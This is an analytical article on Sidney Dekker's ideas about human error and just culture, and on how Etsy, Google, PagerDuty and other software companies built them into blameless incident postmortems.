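# Sidney Dekker's influence on blameless postmortems in software and site reliability engineering

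## Dekker's ideas on human error and just culture

A blameless postmortem is a meeting and written report in which a software team works out how an incident happened, and people can say what they did and why without fear of punishment. An incident is an outage, slowdown or data loss in a running service, serious enough to need a response. Many technology companies now hold these reviews as part of site reliability engineering (SRE), Google's name for running large software services with engineering methods. The reasoning behind them comes from the study of accidents in aviation and medicine, much of it by way of the safety scientist Sidney Dekker. John Allspaw of the online marketplace Etsy drew on Dekker's work in an influential 2012 post.

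Dekker, a Dutch psychologist by training, took a doctorate in cognitive systems engineering at Ohio State University in 1996, according to the Taos Institute's profile *Sidney Dekker, Ph.D*. David Woods, with whom Dekker later wrote, was based at Ohio State, and his group studied how people and machines jointly control hazardous processes. Dekker held posts in Sweden at Linköping and then at Lund University, where people from the software industry later took a master's degree in his field. While a professor at Lund, he learned to fly the Boeing 737 and worked part-time as an airline pilot out of Copenhagen. He then moved to Griffith University in Brisbane and founded its Safety Science Innovation Lab.

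Dekker's two most relevant books here are *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error* and *Just Culture*. He published the first in 2002 as *The Field Guide to Human Error Investigations*, retitled it for the second edition in 2006, and put the words "human error" in quotation marks in the title of the third edition in 2014. *Just Culture* came out in 2007, with second and third editions in 2012 and 2016.

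### The old view and the new view

Dekker starts from two opposed views of error. In the old view, complex systems are basically safe and the people in them are the unreliable part. Human error is therefore the cause of a failure, and investigators can stop once they find one. Dekker also calls this the bad apple theory, according to which the system would be fine if not for a few careless individuals. Managers who accept it dismiss or reprimand the individual, write another procedure, tell everyone to be more vigilant, or replace people with technology.

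Dekker writes in *The Field Guide to Understanding 'Human Error'* (2017 e-book) that each of these remedies has drawbacks. Dismissals teach colleagues to report less, so errors continue but the evidence of them disappears. Extra rules don't remove the gap that always exists between written procedure and actual work, and threats lead people to hide how they actually work. New technology changes people's tasks and creates new ways to fail.

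In the new view, an error is a symptom of trouble deeper in the system. Organisations pursue safety alongside speed, cost and service, and these goals conflict. People at work mostly succeed in reconciling them, and in doing so create whatever safety there is. Their errors are systematically connected to their tools, tasks and surroundings, which will still be there for the next person. An investigation therefore starts with the error and aims for what Dekker calls the second story, an account of the conditions that produced the error.

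One of his examples is a Boeing 747 that crashed as a typhoon approached, while taking off from a runway under construction. The head of the country's aviation administration declared that the signs and lights met international requirements and that human error had led to the disaster. The second story begins with the runway, which lay close and parallel to the correct one and still had runway markings and lights. The first barrier was a kilometre along it, obscured by mist and heavy rain, and pilots had complained for years about the risk of confusion.

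People also blame software failures on human error. After Facebook and WhatsApp went down worldwide for six hours in October 2021, The Times wrote that "it was simply human error". Roblog's review *The Field Guide to Understanding 'Human Error'* contrasts that phrase with Dekker's argument. Dekker makes the strong claim that decades of old-view remedies have had no noticeable effect, but in the chapter where he makes it, he supports it with cases like the runway crash and gives no measurements.

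### Local rationality, hindsight and counterfactuals

The psychological basis of the new view is the principle of local rationality, which is that what people did made sense to them at the time, given their goals, attention and knowledge. Dekker (2002), in *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents*, traces the idea to the economist Herbert Simon, who held that people reason sensibly within narrow limits of knowledge and time. An investigator who applies the principle asks why an action seemed right to the people involved, instead of where they went wrong. Dekker calls the principle an empirical regularity, but his argument for it is close to circular, since he reasons that people would not have acted as they did unless it had made sense to them. The principle is more convincing as a rule of method that requires investigators to keep looking until they understand why the action made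 sense.

The obstacle is hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as foreseeable once it is known. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated the effect in 1975. Dekker shows how it enters real investigations, using as his main case the American Airlines flight that hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995. The official investigators attributed the crew's errors to haste, citing a remark about keeping the speed up in the descent and a four-second exchange, ten minutes later, in which the pilots accepted a more direct runway. Dekker objects that the investigators picked these fragments out of more than half an hour of work because they already had a theme that linked a late departure to a crash. He argues that the pilots had separate reasons for each remark, and that an investigator's job is to put each one back among the events around it and ask what prompted it.

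Investigators can also use hindsight to set a standard that the crew failed to meet. Boeing listed the instruments that would have shown the Cali pilots that they were turning left, towards the mountains. Dekker replies that data can be available without being observable. An indication may be on the panel while the crew are busy with something else and have no reason to look at it. He therefore asks what these people would have noticed while doing this task, rather than what information existed.

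Counterfactuals are statements of what someone should or could have done. After a USAir jet crashed in a storm at Charlotte in 1994, American investigators wrote that it could have flown through the windshear if the crew had held the nose 15 degrees up, set a particular thrust and raised the landing gear on schedule. This may well be true, and Dekker accepts that such statements can help in designing countermeasures, but they do not explain why the crew did something else. They also make confused work look like a series of wrong choices, though the people doing it may not have seen any choice to make. An investigator who finds a "should have" in a draft can replace it with an account of what the person saw, expected and was trying to do.

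Dekker turns all this into a procedure of five steps:

1. Set out the events in the language of the people who do the work, with as little psychological vocabulary as possible.
2. Divide a long sequence into episodes.
3. Reconstruct how the process looked and changed during each episode.
4. Identify what people were trying to achieve, what they were attending to and what they knew.
5. Only then describe the events in general concepts, and link each concept to evidence in the record.

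The order matters, because an investigator who starts with a phrase such as "loss of situation awareness" gives readers nothing to check. Dekker concedes that even a careful result is still an approximation that new evidence can overturn.

### Just culture and the problem of the line

An organisation that understands why an action made sense must still decide how to treat the person who took it. A just culture is an organisation's way of balancing learning from mistakes with holding people accountable for them. This is difficult, Dekker writes in the article *Just culture* (2008), because employers and regulators want to know everything that happened but cannot accept everything that happened. If they respond harshly, people withhold information. Dekker cites a 50 per cent fall in incident reports after Dutch prosecutors took air traffic controllers to court over a near miss. In New Zealand,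 pilots began disabling their cockpit voice recorders after prosecutors won access to the recording from a fatal 1995 crash.

The best-known scheme for striking this balance comes from David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who moved from aviation safety to health care. Marx (2001), in *Patient Safety and the "Just Culture"*, described four kinds of conduct: human error, negligence, recklessness and intentional rule violation. In PSNet's interview *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007), he described three: human error, which is inadvertent; at-risk behaviour, a shortcut whose danger the person does not see or believes to be justified; and reckless behaviour, a conscious choice to put others at risk. Organisations that use the scheme investigate the conditions behind errors, coach people who take shortcuts and discipline those who are reckless. Patient Safety Solutions, in *ISMP on Just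 Culture* (2021), counts five categories in Marx's 2019 version. Marx's central rule is to judge the choice and ignore the outcome, so a surgeon who recklessly skips a safety check faces the same response whether or not a patient is harmed.

Dekker objects that someone has to decide which acts are culpable. Definitions of negligence appeal to "reasonable" skill and "normal" standards, and each of those words requires a further judgement. He argues that people attribute culpability to an act afterwards. In the opening chapter of his third edition, *Retributive and Restorative Just Cultures*, he writes: "there really is no line. There only are people who draw it." The question to settle is who has the power to decide, and whom they consult.

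Marx's categories overlap in one of his own scenarios. A hospital worker drawing blood wants to spare an annoyed patient the bright lights, so she labels the tubes at the nurses' station, knowingly breaking a rule. She labels a stray tube by mistake, and the patient later has a transfusion reaction. Marx classifies the episode as human error, negligence and intentional violation. He also asks whether she would have given the same account if she had known that a deliberate violation could lead to discipline. In 2007 he conceded that local culture decides what counts as reckless. Hospitals tolerate doctors who clean their hands about half the time on their rounds, which outsiders might well call reckless. This concession brings Marx closer to Dekker, but Marx thinks managers can fix shifting norms by taking a stand and enforcing it, while Dekker worries about whose norms they will enforce.

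In PSNet's *In Conversation With… Sidney Dekker, MA, MSc, PhD* (2013), Dekker supports this worry with research by Terry von Thaden in American hospitals, where doctors typically thought the results of just culture procedures were fair and nurses typically thought they were unfair. He would put people of different ranks on the panel, such as an operating theatre nurse when the case concerns a surgeon. In his 2008 article, he also says that a safety department should handle the first response instead of the person's own manager, and that organisations should abolish financial and professional penalties after incidents.

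The interviewer, the physician Robert Wachter, asked about doctors who persistently fail to clean their hands. Dekker answered that he would consider punishment only after ruling out every reasonable explanation in the system, even the colouring of the soap and disinfectant. Wachter objected that a worker could then always complain about the soap. Dekker suggested intervening in medical training instead. His approach therefore also requires someone to draw a line, but his answer leaves open who decides when the explanations have run out.

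Dekker does not reject accountability, but he distinguishes a backward-looking kind, in which someone is punished for what happened, from a forward-looking kind, in which people give an account of what happened and take responsibility for changing it. In the later editions he presents this as a contrast between retributive and restorative justice. Retributive justice involves deciding which rule was broken, who broke it, how serious it was and what that person deserves, while restorative justice involves working out who has been hurt, what they need and who is obliged to meet that need. The people hurt may include the practitioner. Dekker told Wachter about parents who had lost a baby in a forceps delivery and who asked what the hospital was doing to look after the obstetrician. He accepts that an organisation can mix the two forms of justice.

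### The Kalmar nurse

The second edition of *Just Culture* opens with *A Nurse's Error Became a Crime*, in which Dekker meets an intensive care nurse he calls Mara, who has 25 years' experience and a criminal conviction. In May 2002, at a hospital in Kalmar, Sweden, she prepared a drip of Xylocard, a lidocaine drug, for a three-month-old girl with spasms. The solution was ten times too strong, and the child died. A district court convicted her in 2003, and the appeal court added a fine, as The Local reported in *Nurse appeal fails in baby death case*. In April 2006 the Supreme Court upheld her suspended sentence and the fine of 50 days' pay.

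The Swedish Supreme Court's judgment (Högsta domstolen, 2006) closely fits the old view. The judges reasoned that the nurse would have discovered her mistake if she had read the medication log and calculated more carefully, or asked whether the concentration was plausible. They thought it fair to demand this of her because she was experienced, her shift had just begun, the ward had enough staff and the patient was an infant. They acknowledged serious failings in the hospital's routines but held that these did not reduce her own duty to check.

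A new-view account starts from what the nurse had in front of her. The log entry gave 200 mg of Xylocard in 10 ml, added to 40 ml of glucose, but did not record the strength of the product the previous nurse had used. Two 5 ml ampoules at 20 mg/ml contain 200 mg, which in 50 ml makes the prescribed 4 mg/ml. The cabinet also held ampoules at 200 mg/ml beside the weaker ones, and intensive care nurses normally made drips from the stronger ones. The "200" on their package seemed to match the "200" in the log, although the first was a concentration and the second a weight. She took two of the stronger ampoules, which put 2,000 mg into the drip and made it 40 mg/ml.

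The checks failed for separate reasons. A colleague checked the calculation without seeing the empty ampoules. Staff on the children's ward checked it again, but asked only why the dose had doubled from an earlier 2 mg/ml. When the child had more spasms, which an overdose can cause, the doctor suspected the dose was too low and ordered more. The hospital could improve its storage, log format and double-checking routine, but a conviction fixes none of these. It may also have discouraged staff from reporting mistakes. The nurse had reported her own possible mistake, and the case reached the prosecutor only after someone leaked the story to a newspaper.

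Lena Holmqvist, a lecturer in criminal law at Uppsala University, defended the court in the medical journal *Läkartidningen* (2006). She argued that the judges had no alternative under Swedish law, and that convicting the nurse did not clear anyone else, since several people can be guilty of causing the same death. But she also suggested that Sweden might follow Denmark and stop authorities from using a report against the person who filed it, which is the protection Dekker wants. Dekker has written, incorrectly, that the court could not rule out a knowing act. The court found that the nurse meant to prepare 4 mg/ml and took, saw or calculated something wrongly.

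### Dekker's debts

Dekker acknowledges that the two views predate him. In his 2002 paper, he credits the label "old view" to the British psychologist James Reason and to *A Tale of Two Stories*, a 1998 report on patient safety by Woods, Charlotte Miller and the anaesthetist Richard Cook. The idea of second stories also comes from that report. In another paper from his Linköping years, Dekker finds the new view implicit in the work of Paul Fitts and Richard Jones, who studied the errors of American military pilots in the 1940s. Woods and Cook had also argued, in *Perspectives on Human Error*, that the search for causes tends to stop at the "sharp end", the people in direct contact with the hazardous process.

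Dekker takes from Reason the idea that operators inherit defects from designers and managers. He disagrees with Reason about punishment. Reason also drew up a decision tree for judging culpability, and Dekker's 2008 article criticizes its questions. Dekker's step-by-step move from raw events to general concepts follows earlier work by Woods and by Erik Hollnagel, a Danish psychologist. Hollnagel later proposed a shift from "Safety-I", the study of what goes wrong, to "Safety-II", the study of how things usually go right. The review *State of science: evolving perspectives on human error* treats that shift and Dekker's two views as parts of one movement.

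The argument about the line comes from earlier work by the sociologist Howard Becker and the criminologist Nils Christie, who held that societies create deviance and crime by labelling acts. Dekker used it to criticize just culture schemes, and he put the whole body of thought into handbooks that people outside the field could use. Software engineers who talk about second stories or the sharp end are using the ideas of Cook and Woods, even if they learned them from Dekker's books.

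## How Etsy built the blameless postmortem

In May 2012, John Allspaw published "Blameless PostMortems and a Just Culture" on Etsy's engineering blog. Business Insider had just run an article on how Etsy treated mistakes, and Allspaw wanted to explain the method and the reasons for it. He was then senior vice-president of technical operations, according to 404 Tech Support's *Handling incidents, not blame* (2015), and later became chief technology officer. The text also appears on his personal blog, Kitchen Soap, as *Learning from Failure at Etsy*.

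### What the 2012 post took from safety science

Allspaw begins with the usual responses to an engineer whose action brought a site down: dismissal, loss of access or more training. He names Dekker once, for the label "Bad Apple Theory", but draws on more of his work. He defines a just culture as an effort to balance safety and accountability, which matches the subtitle of Dekker's book. He also relies on the idea of local rationality, and on Dekker's argument for it, without using the term.

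Allspaw copies a table from *Behind Human Error* that contrasts first stories with second stories. In first stories, error is the cause and the remedy is to tell people to be more careful. The book dates from 1994, but Dekker joined Woods, Cook and two others as an author only for the 2010 edition, as Psych Safety's *Behind Human Error* notes.

Allspaw says his argument is based on Hollnagel's view that accidents happen because someone believes that the event is impossible, that it has no connection with what they are doing, or that the intended result is worth the risk. Hollnagel rejected the idea that accidents happen because people gamble and lose.

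Engineers at Etsy who contributed to an incident could describe in detail, without fear of punishment, what they did and when, what effects they saw, what they expected, what they had assumed, and how they understood the order of events. Computer logs can record much of what the engineers did and when, and some of the effects they saw, but only the engineers can explain what they expected and assumed. The method therefore depends on their willingness to talk.

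### The case against punishment

Allspaw describes what happens when a company punishes people instead, as a cycle of seven steps:

1. An engineer does something that contributes to an incident.
2. The company punishes, shames, blames or retrains the engineer.
3. Engineers and managers trust each other less, because managers seem to want a scapegoat.
4. Engineers stop giving details of what they did and saw, and work in ways that protect themselves.
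5. Managers know less about daily work, and engineers know less about hidden conditions for failure.
6. Errors become more likely, because nobody can identify those conditions.
7. The cycle starts again.

He cites no source for the cycle. Safety trainers in other industries use a similar "blame cycle", as in SAFTENG's *Eliminating Latent Organizational Weaknesses*, which draws on US government material. Allspaw's reasoning comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

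1. A company needs a detailed account from the people involved if it is to find the conditions behind an incident.
2. People who expect punishment leave out details.
3. If the company does not find those conditions, they will catch out the same engineer or another one.
4. Punishment does not deter enough errors to make up for the lost information.
5. Therefore a company that wants fewer incidents should not punish people for their mistakes.

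Allspaw gives no figures for any of this. The second premise has some support from outside software, such as the fall in incident reports after Dutch prosecutors took air traffic controllers to court. The fourth, which he leaves largely implicit, is the weakest. Hollnagel's point partly supports it, because a threat cannot stop people from making a mistake whose danger they do not see. But in Hollnagel's last case the person sees a risk and decides to take it, and fear of punishment might well change that decision. Marx puts such conduct in separate categories, while Allspaw treats all of it as error.

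Allspaw says this does not let engineers "off the hook", then adds "Well, maybe", depending on what the phrase means. They are not punished, but because they know more about their own error than anyone else, the company expects them to explain it, help design the repairs and teach colleagues how to avoid it. Allspaw reports that engineers who feel safe do this enthusiastically. This practice applies Dekker's idea of forward-looking accountability, and Etsy's facilitators later taught it under Dekker's term. In *Post Mortem Facilitation*, Lauter, Gallego and Hoffman (2016) contrasted restorative justice with retributive justice, which they described as easy and pleasant to carry out.

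Allspaw also answers Dekker's question about who draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. He wants engineers to tell the company where that line is, because managers can't work it out by themselves. He does not describe a procedure for this or say what happens when engineers and managers disagree.

### From incident to timeline

Etsy's *Blameless problem solving* says the company holds a postmortem after a significant incident whose outcome surprised people. Staff applied this broadly. In *Architecting a Post Mortem*, Gallego (2018) recalled facilitating dozens of reviews, on subjects from major site outages to overflowing coffee pots. Surprise is a sensible trigger on Dekker's view because it shows where work differs from what people had imagined or written down.

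Etsy handled near misses less formally. From late 2010 or early 2011, engineers emailed colleagues about their own mistakes, Allspaw told Quartz (*Why Etsy engineers send company-wide emails confessing mistakes they made*). In one email, an engineer explained that a test had passed even though it proved the code was calling a function incorrectly, and that a reviewer had caught the problem in time. Etsy also gave a three-armed sweater each year to whoever had made the most surprising error, regardless of the damage. The custom lasted at least until 2020, when the sweater went to an engineer whose tiny code change had taken down the site, EcommerceBytes reported.

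Daniel Schauenberg, an Etsy engineer and facilitator, describes the main procedure in InfoQ's *Practical Postmortems at Etsy*. The people closest to the incident open an entry in Morgue, a web application that Etsy wrote to record postmortems and released as open source. They enter when the outage began and ended and add the graphs they were looking at. Morgue copies in the logs of the chat channels where engineers coordinated the response and stores images and links to follow-up tasks. Etsy has since archived the public version, which its developers last changed in 2019, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms.

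Schauenberg advises people to include as much as possible at this stage, because their own experience of the incident has already biased the timeline. This guards against the selective use of evidence that Dekker found in the Cali investigation. In *The Field Guide to Understanding 'Human Error'*, Dekker also warns that a bare sequence of events leaves out a lot, because workload, fatigue and distraction are hard to interpret without knowing how much time passed. Chat logs help because every message has a timestamp.

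### The facilitator's questions

Before the postmortem, a facilitator who had no part in the incident reads the timeline and talks to the people who might expect blame. *Debriefing Facilitation Guide* (Allspaw, Evans and Schauenberg, 2016) recommends reminding them that hindsight makes their decisions feel embarrassing. The guide grew out of an internal course of seminars, a workshop and supervised practice, with Dekker's *Field Guide* as its textbook. By 2016, more non-engineers than engineers had taken the course. Facilitators don't need to know the system under review, which is the first point in LeadDev's *5 takeaways from running 50 postmortems* (2024), written by a former teacher of the course. Not knowing the system lets them ask basic questions without embarrassment.

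Everyone who worked on the response attends the postmortem, and anyone else at the company may come. In a typical hour, Schauenberg writes, the group spends 30 to 40 minutes going through the timeline, 10 to 15 on discussion, and five to ten on writing down repairs. The facilitator steps in when someone uses hindsight, follows a single person's theory, or judges a decision by its result. Phrases such as "should have" and "failed to" are warning signs of counterfactuals.

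The questions themselves come largely from the psychologist Gary Klein. In the late 1980s Klein and his colleagues developed the Critical Decision Method, in which an interviewer divides an event into critical moments and asks what people noticed, expected and wanted at each one. The questions cover the same ground as Dekker's reconstruction of people's goals, attention and knowledge. Allspaw and colleagues match them to the kinds of remark people make:

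| A participant's remark | The facilitator's question |
|---|---|
| Something seemed a little off. | What did you see or hear that made it seem off? |
| I decided to page the engineer on call. | Have you ever decided against it in a similar situation? |
| I knew I had to fix it before going home. | How did you know? |
| Obviously I didn't want to do it that way. | Is that obvious to everyone here? |

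Etsy's (2016) post announcing the guide includes an example adapted from real meeting notes. Phil, an engineer, has caused a nine-minute outage. He tells the group that he wasn't paying attention and apologises. The others are relieved and ready to write down "engineer error", but the facilitator puts Phil's code change on the screen and asks him to go back to the moments before he released it. Two colleagues had reviewed and approved the change. Phil had then waited for the automatic tests and looked at the results page, which he now opens for the room.

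A colleague reads out that eight tests failed. Phil says the page shows zero, then enlarges the text and sees an eight. The facilitator asks who else first saw a zero, and most people raise their hands. The facilitator had seen one too. The page uses a small italic font with a slash through each zero, so zeros and eights look alike. The head of the testing team, which had recently redesigned the page, makes a note to change it.

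Accepting Phil's explanation, that he was careless, would have left the page unchanged for the next engineer. He had looked at the right page and misread it, as most of his colleagues did. This also illustrates Dekker's distinction between data that are available and data that people can observe. The show of hands is weak evidence, because people raised their hands after learning the answer and perhaps out of sympathy with Phil. The font is also only part of the second story. Phil was able to release code that had failed eight tests, and a facilitator could have asked why the process relied on someone reading a number.

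### "How" instead of "why"

Etsy's facilitators learn to ask "how" instead of "why", on the grounds that "why" invites people to defend themselves or name a single cause. Allspaw developed this view in a dispute over the "five whys", a method in which investigators ask why a problem happened, then why its cause happened, and repeat the question until they reach a root cause. Toyota's founder, Sakichi Toyoda, devised the method in the 1930s, according to Atlassian's *In defense of 5 whys*.

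Allspaw's criticism of the five whys was fairly mild at first. In Kitchen Soap's *Each necessary, but only jointly sufficient* (2012), he argued that outages in complex systems have no single root cause. They need several contributing causes, each necessary but none enough without the others. He still thought the five whys could help a company start thinking critically. By the time of Kitchen Soap's *The Infinite Hows (or, the Dangers Of The Five Whys)* (2014), he wanted engineers to discard the method.

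Allspaw's example, which he admits is something of a straw man, is a server that failed because someone used an obscure subsystem in the wrong way. The engineer did not know how to use it, and the remaining answers lead to poor training and a manager who neglected it. Allspaw objects that the use is "wrong" only in hindsight, since the engineer would have thought it right at the time. Each answer also determines the next question, so the investigator misses everything else that contributed. If someone asked how the engineer had gone about the work, the answer might cover tests, code reviews, design compromises and time pressure. Allspaw also suggests asking why a failure did not happen today, a question with no single answer.

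Bill Wilson, a root cause investigator, replied under the essay that specialists had adopted Dekker's ideas years before and routinely looked for many causes. He added that complexity makes causes hard to trace but does not eliminate them. Allspaw agreed, and said he was criticising how web companies commonly used the method. Another reader pointed out that a company in the habit of blaming people could do so just as easily with "how" questions. This seems right. Etsy's own practice also suggests that the wording matters less than Allspaw implies, since Schauenberg tells facilitators to ask why people took particular actions.

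### Counterfactuals and the Knight Capital loss

Allspaw uses Dekker's work on counterfactuals in most detail in *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), published on Kitchen Soap. Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more than $460 million after a software failure on 1 August 2012. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, gave the official account in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order settling its case against the firm.

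A technician had copied new code to seven of eight servers. The eighth still held an old trading function, and a setting meant to turn on the new code turned on the old function there instead. Years earlier, Knight had moved the counter that stopped this function once it had filled an order, so the function kept sending more. In 45 minutes the firm sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212, according to the SEC. Staff then removed the new code from the other seven servers, which set off the old function there too.

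The regulator listed what Knight lacked, including a second technician to check the installation and written incident procedures. It also noted that staff had not acted on 97 automated emails sent before the market opened. Allspaw accepts that a regulator has to compare conduct with rules but warns engineers not to read the result as a postmortem. The rules required "reasonably designed" controls, and he argues that people judge this by the outcome and would have passed Knight's controls the day before. Going back to the previous version of the code was also a normal response. He would have asked what convinced the technician that all eight servers had the new code, and whether staff had seen such emails before and trusted them.

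A reader who signed as JC objected that the regulator had required independent limits on automated trading since 2010 to contain this kind of failure. Allspaw replied that broken rules do not explain what people did. He is right about explanation, but he goes too far in claiming that the regulator's order is no guide to prevention. Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving its router with those entering it. Another firm could learn from that, and Dekker allows counterfactuals for this purpose.

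Richard Cook wrote that an objective postmortem is a fantasy because warning people about hindsight bias does not remove it. Allspaw agreed, and added that logs precise to the millisecond may lead engineers to think there is more truth to find in them. Etsy's reliance on chat logs carries the same risk. Allspaw's 2014 essay advises interviewers to hear people's stories before showing them any data that might "refresh" their memory, but Etsy's meetings mostly followed the chat transcript.

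### Learning before fixing

In the Knight essay, Allspaw wrote that the goals of a postmortem are to explain the event and to produce recommendations. Three years later, he and his co-authors wrote in the guide that the goal is to learn, and that a good meeting may produce no repairs. Facilitators tell participants that the same incident may happen again.

One practical reason is that people propose repairs before they have heard the whole story, and those proposals often turn out to be pointless once the full timeline is known. In Phil's case, an early repair would have been a reminder to pay attention. People also want to do something after a painful outage, and what they add can create new ways to fail. The guide's example is the "dashboard trap", in which each incident leads to another graph that engineers must check, until they can no longer pick out the important ones. Dekker makes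 the same complaint about new technology in general.

The other reason is that the people involved were doing normal work on a normal day, so their accounts show colleagues how the system usually keeps running, a subject that interests both Hollnagel and Dekker. Etsy says that after one complicated outage, the facilitator asked each engineer to draw the system on a whiteboard. Together the drawings gave a fuller picture than any one engineer had, and colleagues could correct one another's misunderstandings as they drew.

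Participants therefore collect ideas for repairs, and a small group meets about two working days later, after what the guide calls "soak time", to choose the ones worth doing. The group looks for tasks that are specific, measurable and achievable, and the guide refers to Dekker's *Field Guide* for these criteria. In Schauenberg's earlier description, teams wrote the tasks down at the end of the meeting and aimed to finish them within 30 days. Some stayed open for more than six months, and Etsy closed others after nobody had worked on them for a year.

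He acknowledges other failures. Some incidents are too complicated to cover in an hour, or even two, and the group runs out of time before it discusses repairs. A repair may address the wrong thing, or the system may change before anyone carries it out. Participants also slip back into the old view, and those closest to the incident are often quick to condemn themselves. In his part of the 2016 talk, Gallego prepared facilitators for this by teaching them to expect bias and point it out without shaming anyone, an approach he called blame awareness.

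A facilitator has less control over what happens outside the meeting. Allspaw and colleagues warn that people who fear retribution, including subtle social retribution, will stay silent, which makes an effective meeting nearly impossible. They judge a meeting successful if at least one person learned something that will affect their work and at least half of those present would attend another. A company could meet both standards without having fewer or shorter outages, and the guide contains no figures on whether Etsy's outages became fewer or shorter.

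## How the practice spread, and the part played by Lund graduates

Google made the blameless postmortem an established part of site reliability engineering with a 2016 book by its engineers on how they run the company's services. The fifteenth chapter, *Postmortem Culture*, describes blameless postmortems as a tenet of the discipline and traces blameless culture to health care and avionics, where mistakes can be fatal. A footnote mentions Etsy's Morgue. The chapter cites Allspaw's 2012 post, and it cites a medical article on just culture when it warns that blame leads people to hide problems, but it does not cite Dekker.

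Other chapters are similar. Google's *Being On-Call* cites Allspaw's post and an essay from *Web Operations*, a 2010 collection that Allspaw co-edited. For *Lessons Learned from Other Industries*, the editors interviewed colleagues who had worked in other fields, including a lifeguard and a nuclear engineer from a US Navy submarine. That chapter likens the postmortem to "corrective and preventative action", a method of finding root causes so that a problem does not recur. The postmortem chapter does not name Dekker, but his 2002 paper and the third edition of the *Field Guide* are in the book's *Bibliography*, so at least one contributor probably knew his work.

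Google also wrote postmortems before Allspaw published his post. Its archive holds thousands, going back to 2009, according to the chapter *Postmortem Culture* in its 2018 workbook. Google therefore did not get the habit of writing postmortems from Allspaw's post, though it may have got some of its reasoning for keeping them blameless there. Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* now has a completely rewritten second edition, and the company may work differently today.

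### How Google's version differs from Etsy's

Google asks staff to assume that their colleagues meant well and acted correctly, given what they knew at the time. This is a stronger claim than Dekker's local rationality, which leaves open whether an action was right. The two companies differ more in procedure:

| | Etsy | Google |
|---|---|---|
| When to hold one | After a significant incident whose outcome surprised people | When an incident crosses a threshold set in advance, or a stakeholder asks |
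| Main product | A meeting led by a trained facilitator | A document that senior engineers review |
| Causes | Several contributing conditions, with no single root cause | "Root causes and trigger" |
| Repairs | Optional; a small group chooses them later | Expected, each with an owner, a priority and a tracking number |

Google's thresholds for a postmortem cover visible downtime, lost data, slow recovery, monitoring failures, and cases where the on-call engineer had to step in, for example by rolling back a release. Teams that set thresholds in advance don't have to argue about whether an incident deserves a review. But a small incident that surprised people may fall below the thresholds, and then someone has to ask for a postmortem.

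Google and Etsy disagree most about repairs. Google's workbook calls a postmortem without action items ineffective, whereas Etsy's guide says a good meeting may produce none. Google argues that teams often forget repairs nobody tracks. Etsy's experience supports this, since some of its tasks stayed open for more than six months.

Google illustrates the point with an incident of its own. Engineers were retiring a rack of machines with an automated process, which erased the disks but failed at a later step, so they ran it again. The list of machines to erase was now empty, and a bug made the software treat an empty list as no restriction. Within minutes it had erased the disks of every machine of that type worldwide. Users noticed only slightly slower service during the two days it took to reinstall the machines. A similar incident happened three years later, and Google reports that the earlier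 repairs made it much smaller and slower.

The workbook includes a bad and a good postmortem of this incident. The bad one holds a single engineer responsible, complains of "careless ignorance" and proposes to make humans less error-prone. The good one looks for gaps in the system's design, as Dekker would. Google is less careful about counterfactuals. One of its examples of blameless wording is a remark that the on-call engineer missed training that would have let them end the outage sooner. An Etsy facilitator would probably have interrupted, because the remark, though polite and anonymous, explains the delay by something that did not happen.

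Google also rewards people in public. At a company meeting in 2014, an engineer described a release that took down a critical service for four minutes, although he had tested it thoroughly and reversed it at once. Colleagues gave him two small bonuses, and an audience of thousands, including the founders, applauded. Twice a year, the engineers who complete the most repairs receive small gifts. This may help clear the backlog, but rewarding the number of repairs could favour easy ones.

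### PagerDuty and other companies

PagerDuty, whose software alerts on-call engineers, drew directly on Dekker. Its *The Blameless Postmortem*, part of a public guide, opens with the *Field Guide*, explains the old view, the new view and the bad apple theory, and tells teams that they must follow the new view if they want to learn. It also takes the idea of being blame-aware from J. Paul Reed, who later graduated from Lund, and "how" questions from Allspaw. Its remedies for bias, such as starting the timeline before the incident and working forwards, come from the engineer Lindsay Holmwood.

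PagerDuty advises facilitators to refer to an unspecified responder instead of the person who acted, since anyone could have made the same mistake. This spares people embarrassment but conflicts with Dekker's method, because an investigator who applies local rationality needs to know what the particular people involved saw and expected. In Etsy's example, the group discovered the misleading font because the facilitator asked Phil what he had looked at.

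*From Accident to Investment*, published by Code for America, a non-profit that works on software for public services, is the clearest record of someone moving from Allspaw to Dekker. Its writer read Allspaw's post in 2012, then read Dekker's *Just Culture* and *Field Guide*, and introduced blameless postmortems at one company and then at Code for America. The meetings still concentrated on repairs until the writer attended a session with Allspaw and studied Etsy's guide, which suggests that the books alone did not teach people how to run the meeting.

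Other companies spread the practice without mentioning Dekker. Atlassian's *How to run a blameless postmortem* names Google and Etsy as advocates and asks teams to find the "true root cause(s)". Its success story concerns an engineer whose syntax error took the whole company down for 45 minutes. Managers did not punish the engineer, and the company added an automatic check and eventually removed people from that configuration process. Sparing the engineer punishment fits the new view, but Dekker lists replacing people with technology among the typical remedies of the old one. At the software company Salesforce, Finn-Braun, in *From Blame to Blameless*, recommends "how" over "why" and "retrospective" over "postmortem", on the grounds that nobody has died. The article refers readers to a talk by Brené Brown, a researcher who writes about shame, for more on the human tendency to blame.

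### Dekker's 2017 talk to the industry

Dekker addressed software companies himself at the 2017 DevOps Enterprise Summit in San Francisco. DevOps is a movement to bring software developers and operations staff closer together. In *The Pursuit of Success & Averting Drift into Failure*, Dekker (2017) argued that anything that discourages honesty, disclosure and learning is bad for a business. He said people keep quiet because the reward is immediate and certain, as when a co-pilot avoids trouble with the captain, while the benefit of speaking up is delayed and uncertain. He thought software companies made this worse, because people change jobs so often that they may leave before a problem they noticed does any harm.

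Dekker also criticized the habit of counting small errors to predict disasters. The crew of the Macondo drilling rig had gone more than six years without a recorded injury or incident before the rig blew up. A DuPont plant in La Porte, Texas, had signs urging staff to take care when driving and walking before a gas release killed four workers there. He cited figures showing that airlines that report more incidents have fewer passenger deaths. Dekker chose the rig and the plant knowing that both cases had ended in disaster. They prove that a clean record does not guarantee safety, but to show that it is a sign of danger, one would need to know how many sites with similar records had no disaster.

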